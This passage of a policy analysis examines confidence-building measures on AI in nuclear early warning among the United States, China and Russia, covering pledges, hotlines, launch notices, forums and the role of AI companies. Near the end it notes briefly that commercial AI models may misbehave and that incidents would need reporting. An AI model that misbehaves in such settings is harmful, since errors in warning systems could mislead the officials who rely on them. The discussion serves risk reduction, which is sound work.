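Non-intrusion ranks above human control because a victim can at least search its own computers for signs of intrusion. The order of the middle rows depends on how much access governments would grant. If governments allowed no visits, test standards and the rule on alerts would rank at the bottom with human control.

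### When an uncheckable promise is worth making

According to Coe and Vaynman's formula, the main condition for a promise to last when nobody can detect cheating is that cheating gains almost nothing. Several promises about warning software meet this condition better than missile limits do. Hiding extra missiles gives a country an advantage over its rival, whereas secretly letting a single program raise alerts gives it a little speed and a higher risk of starting a war by mistake, in which it would be among the first victims.

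By the same reasoning, Lin thinks governments can do more by showing restraint in their own systems than by making agreements about other countries' systems. He considers an AI application less risky if people have time to review its output, can compare that output with known facts, and can rely on the rest of the system when the AI is off. A military would benefit from applying these tests even if its rivals ignored them.

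The reasoning does not hold when a government believes that its forces' survival depends on speed. If Chinese planners thought that their silos would survive only with an automatic alert, the gain from cheating would be large, and a promise that nobody could check would be weak evidence about their software. Protecting the missiles better would then help more than improving the wording of the promise.

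A promise that cannot be checked does harm if the other side relaxes its defences because of it. Suppose a country suffers 20 intrusions a year into its command networks and catches 80 per cent, so four go unnoticed. A pledge then halves the intrusions to ten. If the country responds by cutting its security staff and catches only 40 per cent, six go unnoticed, and it is less safe than before the pledge. A military could become less safe in the same way if it removed a radar check because a rival had promised to keep its own software under control.

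## What Washington, Beijing and Moscow have been willing to accept

The United States, China and Russia all say they want to avoid an accidental nuclear war, but each has turned down measures that might help. American officials usually ask for information. Chinese officials prefer promises about how the United States will behave, and Russian officials have often made nuclear talks depend on the war in Ukraine.

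### The United States

Bessent, quoted by Lonergan, justified the AI incident channel as a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. American officials have asked for similar transparency on missile tests, nuclear numbers and exercises. Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* reports that they find Chinese signals hard to read, especially what they call "grey zone" tactics, meaning coercion that stops short of open force. The United States also gives up relatively little by being open, because Congress and the press already make much of its nuclear planning public.

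Washington is less willing to limit its own choices. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing nuclear escalation in a conventional war, according to Perry World House. Saalman notes that the Trump administration's 2025 AI action plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation. For conventional weapons the Pentagon requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", a weaker standard than the human control it has promised for nuclear decisions. Non-binding measures suit this preference for flexibility. A president can adopt them without Congress, as Lawfare points out, and the next president can drop them just as easily.

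Missile defence is the hardest American interest for China and Russia to accept. In January 2025 Trump announced a large expansion of air and missile defences, now called the Golden Dome. Chinese and Russian planners have to estimate how many of their missiles would get through it after an American first strike. The fewer they expect to get through, the riskier it looks to delay a launch while they check a doubtful alarm. China and Russia jointly criticised the programme in May 2025.

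### China

Chinese officials often say that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, because disclosure helps the stronger side. Suppose two countries each need 10 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and one has 100 while the other has 1,000. If a surprise strike would destroy 85 per cent of either force, they would keep 15 and 150. If an exchange of information let the attacker find and destroy 95 per cent, they would keep 5 and 50, and only the smaller country would lose its deterrent. The argument weakens as China's arsenal grows (it had about 600 warheads in 2025), but it still has force while the United States has several thousand.

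Among nuclear intentions, Beijing most wants to discuss no first use. In July 2024 it proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers promise by treaty not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The United States has always refused, partly because it protects allies with the threat of nuclear use. American officials also doubt that anyone could check such a promise. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to Washington's own promises of human control.

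Attempts to bring China into nuclear arms control talks have mostly failed. In 2020 the first Trump administration invited China to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna, but China declined. A Chinese official said that Beijing would gladly take part once the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level. American and Chinese officials did hold a day of arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2025 its Foreign Ministry called three-way disarmament talks "neither reasonable nor realistic".

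Beijing has been much keener to talk about AI, where it wants to help write the rules. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a new international AI organisation in 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that major countries should not seek "absolute military advantage through AI", a principle aimed mainly at the United States. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's security. Tsinghua CISS would leave early warning for later and start the renewed official dialogue with misuse by non-state groups, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because that offers the clearest chance of early cooperation.

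Chinese scholars are more receptive to Cold War methods than the official record suggests. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argues in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* that Washington and Moscow kept up professional contacts despite their hostility, and that Washington and Beijing should do the same in cyberspace, space and AI. He was encouraged that the two militaries had begun to discuss "crisis" prevention after years of talking only about "accidents". In another 2026 publication, Tsinghua CISS says sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic and recommends small practical steps instead, citing the Cold War hotlines. Xiao thinks any such step has to overcome the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe. These scholars take part in unofficial dialogues with Americans, so they are probably more open to such ideas than the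 officers who would have to carry them out. Those officers are more likely to share the objection that safety rules encourage American patrols near China's coast.

### Russia

In June 2023 the Biden administration offered to discuss nuclear weapons separately from other disputes. Moscow turned the offer down, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov explained in January 2024 that Russia could not discuss strategic stability while the West was arming Ukraine. Even so, in September 2025, with the war still going on, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same.

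The Quincy Institute recommended that Washington accept the offer together with steps towards verification. Experts consulted by Chatham House thought a one-year moratorium would need further confidence-building measures to make a follow-on agreement more likely. The treaty expired without a deal. Kimball judged that, by September 2026, the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons, despite promising a "new era" of multilateral arms control.

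Russia mainly resists other governments' definitions on AI. In a 2024 document, it told the United Nations that "meaningful human control" was an inappropriate concept that had no general relation to law and only politicised discussions. The same document, however, lists practical ways to control autonomous weapons, including timely deactivation, tests in real operating conditions and trained operators. Moscow may therefore accept specific procedures more readily than a shared principle.

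Russia has no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. Su and colleagues report that in December 2024 one of its commanders, General Karakaev, called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", since Russia had not fully studied the AI it was introducing even for routine operations. This was a commander's practical judgement about the present, so it leaves room for a later change and does not commit the government to anything.

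### Whether a crisis has to come first

Crises since the Cuban missile crisis give little support to the belief that rivals will accept confidence-building measures only after a bad scare. The hotline encouraged that belief because Washington and Moscow agreed on it eight months after the Cuban crisis.

| Crisis or scare | What followed within about two years |
|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | The direct line, agreed in 1963 |
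| American false alarms, 1979–80 | No new agreement |
| Soviet war scare, 1983 | Fax machines for the hotline, which Washington had proposed before the scare |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No new agreement; the plan for a joint warning centre came in 1998 |
| Taiwan Strait crisis, 1995–96 | US–Chinese maritime safety talks, agreed in 1998 |
| Embassy bombing in Belgrade, 1999 | China suspended military contacts |
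| Hainan collision, 2001 | No new agreement; Washington cut back military contacts |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | China suspended several channels for 15 months |

Two of the eight crises led to a new agreement in that time. Governments also reached several agreements without a crisis, including the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, the 1988 agreement on launch notices and the Chinese–Russian agreement of 2009. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, and others would choose different cases, but a crisis seems neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement.

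The Cuban missile crisis was unusual because both leaders blamed part of the danger on slow communication, and in 1960 a magazine editor had already publicly urged the two governments to set up a direct line. After the Hainan collision, Beijing blamed the American aircraft for being there at all, so a better phone line would not have removed the cause of the dispute. A scare caused by a software fault might turn out more like Cuba, because neither government would have intended it.

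### Rough equality and regular contact

McGuire (2026), in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, finds that the superpowers made strategic arms agreements only when they were at overall parity or when one of them had decided that it could not win. The main example of the second case is the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted those terms because he had concluded that his country could not afford the race. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, estimates that American AI laboratories are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. McGuire argues that neither country will accept limits as long as China believes it can catch up, and wants Washington to convince Beijing that it can't.

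Confidence-building measures do not seem to need the same equality. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. Russia's arsenal was many times larger than China's when the two countries agreed on launch notices in 2009. A launch notice or a hotline does not affect which side is ahead, so the weaker side loses less by accepting it.

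Lonergan treats the new US–Chinese contacts as confidence-building rather than arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no enforcement or verification. McGuire also supports a dialogue on AI risks, which is consistent with Lonergan's view. One commentary in Chinese state media suggested penalties for governments that fail to report an incident. If Beijing pressed for them, it could weaken the distinction between confidence-building and arms control, and Washington would probably then judge the contacts as it judges a treaty.

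Regular official contact is the condition least met in 2026. American and Soviet negotiators worked out the 1971 agreement during the SALT talks, where the same people had been meeting since 1969. Trump and Xi have met three times this year, more often than Cold War leaders usually did, but the specialists who would have to write a message form or a test procedure have met much less.

### The three pairs

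| Type of measure | United States and Russia | United States and China | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lines | Since 1963 | Since 1998, often unanswered in crises; AI channel agreed in 2026 | Leaders since 1998, defence ministries since 2008 |
| Launch notices | In force since 1988 | None | In force since 2009 |
| Shared warning data | One temporary centre | None | Russian technical help, but no announced exchange |
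| Rules for military encounters | Binding, 1972 and 1989 | Voluntary, 2014 | Agreement on dangerous military activities, 1994 |
| Human control of nuclear use | No joint promise | Joint promise, 2024 | No joint promise |
| Talks on AI | No official dialogue announced | Official dialogue | Consultations on military AI, 2024 |

Of the three pairs of countries, the United States and Russia have the most arrangements for managing nuclear risk and the least contact about AI. They could discuss warning software under the consultation clause of the 1971 agreement, without creating a new forum. But Washington sees China as its AI competitor and has shown little interest in raising the subject with Moscow.

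The United States and China, by contrast, have an AI dialogue but lack the basic nuclear arrangements that an AI measure could be added to.

China's agreements with Russia show that Beijing will accept nuclear measures with a partner it trusts politically. In 1994 the two countries promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and China later agreed to exchange detailed launch notices with Russia, which it still does not do with the United States. Beijing may therefore care less about what an agreement contains than about who asks for it. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) lists growing coordination between Moscow and Beijing among the difficulties for American diplomacy. The two governments have jointly called for multilateral talks on autonomous weapons, but they differ on AI governance frameworks. Russia has called discussion of them premature, while China wants a leading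 role in creating them.

Russian help with China's warning network gives the two countries a particular reason to exchange fault reports. If their warning networks share any code, one error could affect both.

### Three powers, five powers or the United Nations

Moscow demands that Britain and France take part, and Beijing objects to joining talks on arsenal sizes with two powers whose arsenals are much larger. Going from three governments to five would raise the number of pairs from three to ten, adding disputes that could stall a meeting. A three-way format that left out arsenal sizes might satisfy China but would not meet Russia's demand, which is one reason to doubt that the dialogue promised in Shenzhen in November will produce much soon.

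In 2015 the five recognised nuclear powers used their regular process to publish a joint glossary of nuclear terms, after several years of work led by China. The glossary had little immediate effect on policy, but a similar one defining "alert", "malfunction" and "human control" would be useful before anyone tried to write an incident notice. Unofficial US–Chinese dialogues already include work on terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The five-power process leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

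The United Nations is open to every state, and it is the forum the nuclear powers like least. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command as a cautious step limited by great-power rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons have raised objections too. Su and colleagues report that Washington dropped the sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration because officials from such states feared that it would legitimise nuclear use as long as a human ordered it.

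Russia prefers the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, which works by consensus, so Moscow can block what it dislikes. Russian diplomats said they had voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons for the second year running because its goal was unacceptable (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). In June 2026 Russia again said that it attached great importance to international discussion of military AI (Russian Federation, 2026).

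Su and colleagues think a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons is unrealistic. They suggest discussing risk reduction in existing bilateral and multilateral settings, and using summits on military AI to try out ideas. That seems right for general principles, but a warning centre's procedures are too sensitive for a large meeting. States without nuclear weapons can still help by providing money and meeting places. *Reducing Nuclear Risks* (Williams, 2026) sets out six practical options for these states, based on interviews with nuclear policy experts around the world.

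### AI as an easier way into nuclear talks

Perry World House thinks concern about AI could give nuclear talks the momentum they lack. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement in May, and a treaty among three large nuclear powers looks remote. The centre also answers two common objections. An agreement need not be out of date within months, because militaries adopt new technology slowly. Governments can also refer to some testing standards without exposing secret programmes, because AI comes from the commercial world and those standards are already public.

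The best evidence for this view is the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. China agreed to a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons even though it had suspended nuclear talks four months earlier.

Votes at the United Nations a year later suggest the opposite. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, a committee of the General Assembly approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions, but approved the one about nuclear command on the same day by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists Argentina, Burundi, Israel and North Korea among the eight, alongside the four nuclear powers that also opposed it in the full Assembly. The nuclear powers might be more flexible in private talks among themselves, but Saalman notes that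 China's November 2025 white paper returned to the broader wording "relevant weapon systems".

McGuire's argument is a further reason for caution, because if both governments regard leadership in AI as vital to their survival, they will be as suspicious of each other over AI as they are over nuclear weapons. Talks are probably easier to begin when the subject is AI, but they become difficult again once they turn to a particular warning system.

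### Which proposals experts favour

Experts have listed many measures but have rarely rated how feasible or valuable each one would be. Wehsener and colleagues come closest. They sort measures into four groups (limits on AI in weapons, shared standards, education and exchange of good practice, and better crisis communication) and arrange the options by how much effort and international collaboration each requires. Their scale for limits on AI runs from a public statement by an official, through national declarations and bilateral commitments, to a multilateral agreement among states with nuclear weapons.

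The scale measures effort, which is only a rough guide to feasibility. A launch-notice agreement between Washington and Beijing would take little work because the text already exists, but the two governments have not signed one. Value is even harder to rate. Xiao quotes Sisson's admission that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the likelihood of any kind of AI-powered crisis.

Participants in a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists judged AI in nuclear research and development to be less risky and AI in decision support to be potentially extremely risky, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Measures covering decision support would therefore be the most valuable if they worked, but governments have been least willing to discuss them.

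### Private suppliers

In the Cold War, governments made promises about weapons they had developed and controlled, but companies now own much of the most capable AI. Su and colleagues report that OpenAI and Microsoft work with the Los Alamos laboratory on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. The roundtable's participants wanted AI companies to set their own red lines against the use of their models in nuclear launch authority.

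A company's red line does little to reassure a foreign government, because the company's own government may demand a change or buy from another supplier. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline in a dispute over the safeguards on its models. The Federation of American Scientists presents the dispute as a lesson in what happens when industry and government disagree. Chinese companies have even less room to refuse their government in public. Chinese and Western companies can still make shared commitments. In Seoul in 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined Western companies in promising not to develop or deploy models whose severe risks they could not keep within acceptable limits. None of these promises covers the specialised programs that sort radar tracks.

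Companies matter more directly to the incident channel, because the developer of a commercial model will usually know it has misbehaved before any official does, and a government can't notify a rival of an incident it doesn't know about. The roundtable's policy options include regular channels through which developers, military operators and laboratories would report incidents to one another. Developers would also need to learn what a warning officer would consider serious. Participants complained that policymakers know too little about current models to write precise rules, and that developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems might behave there.
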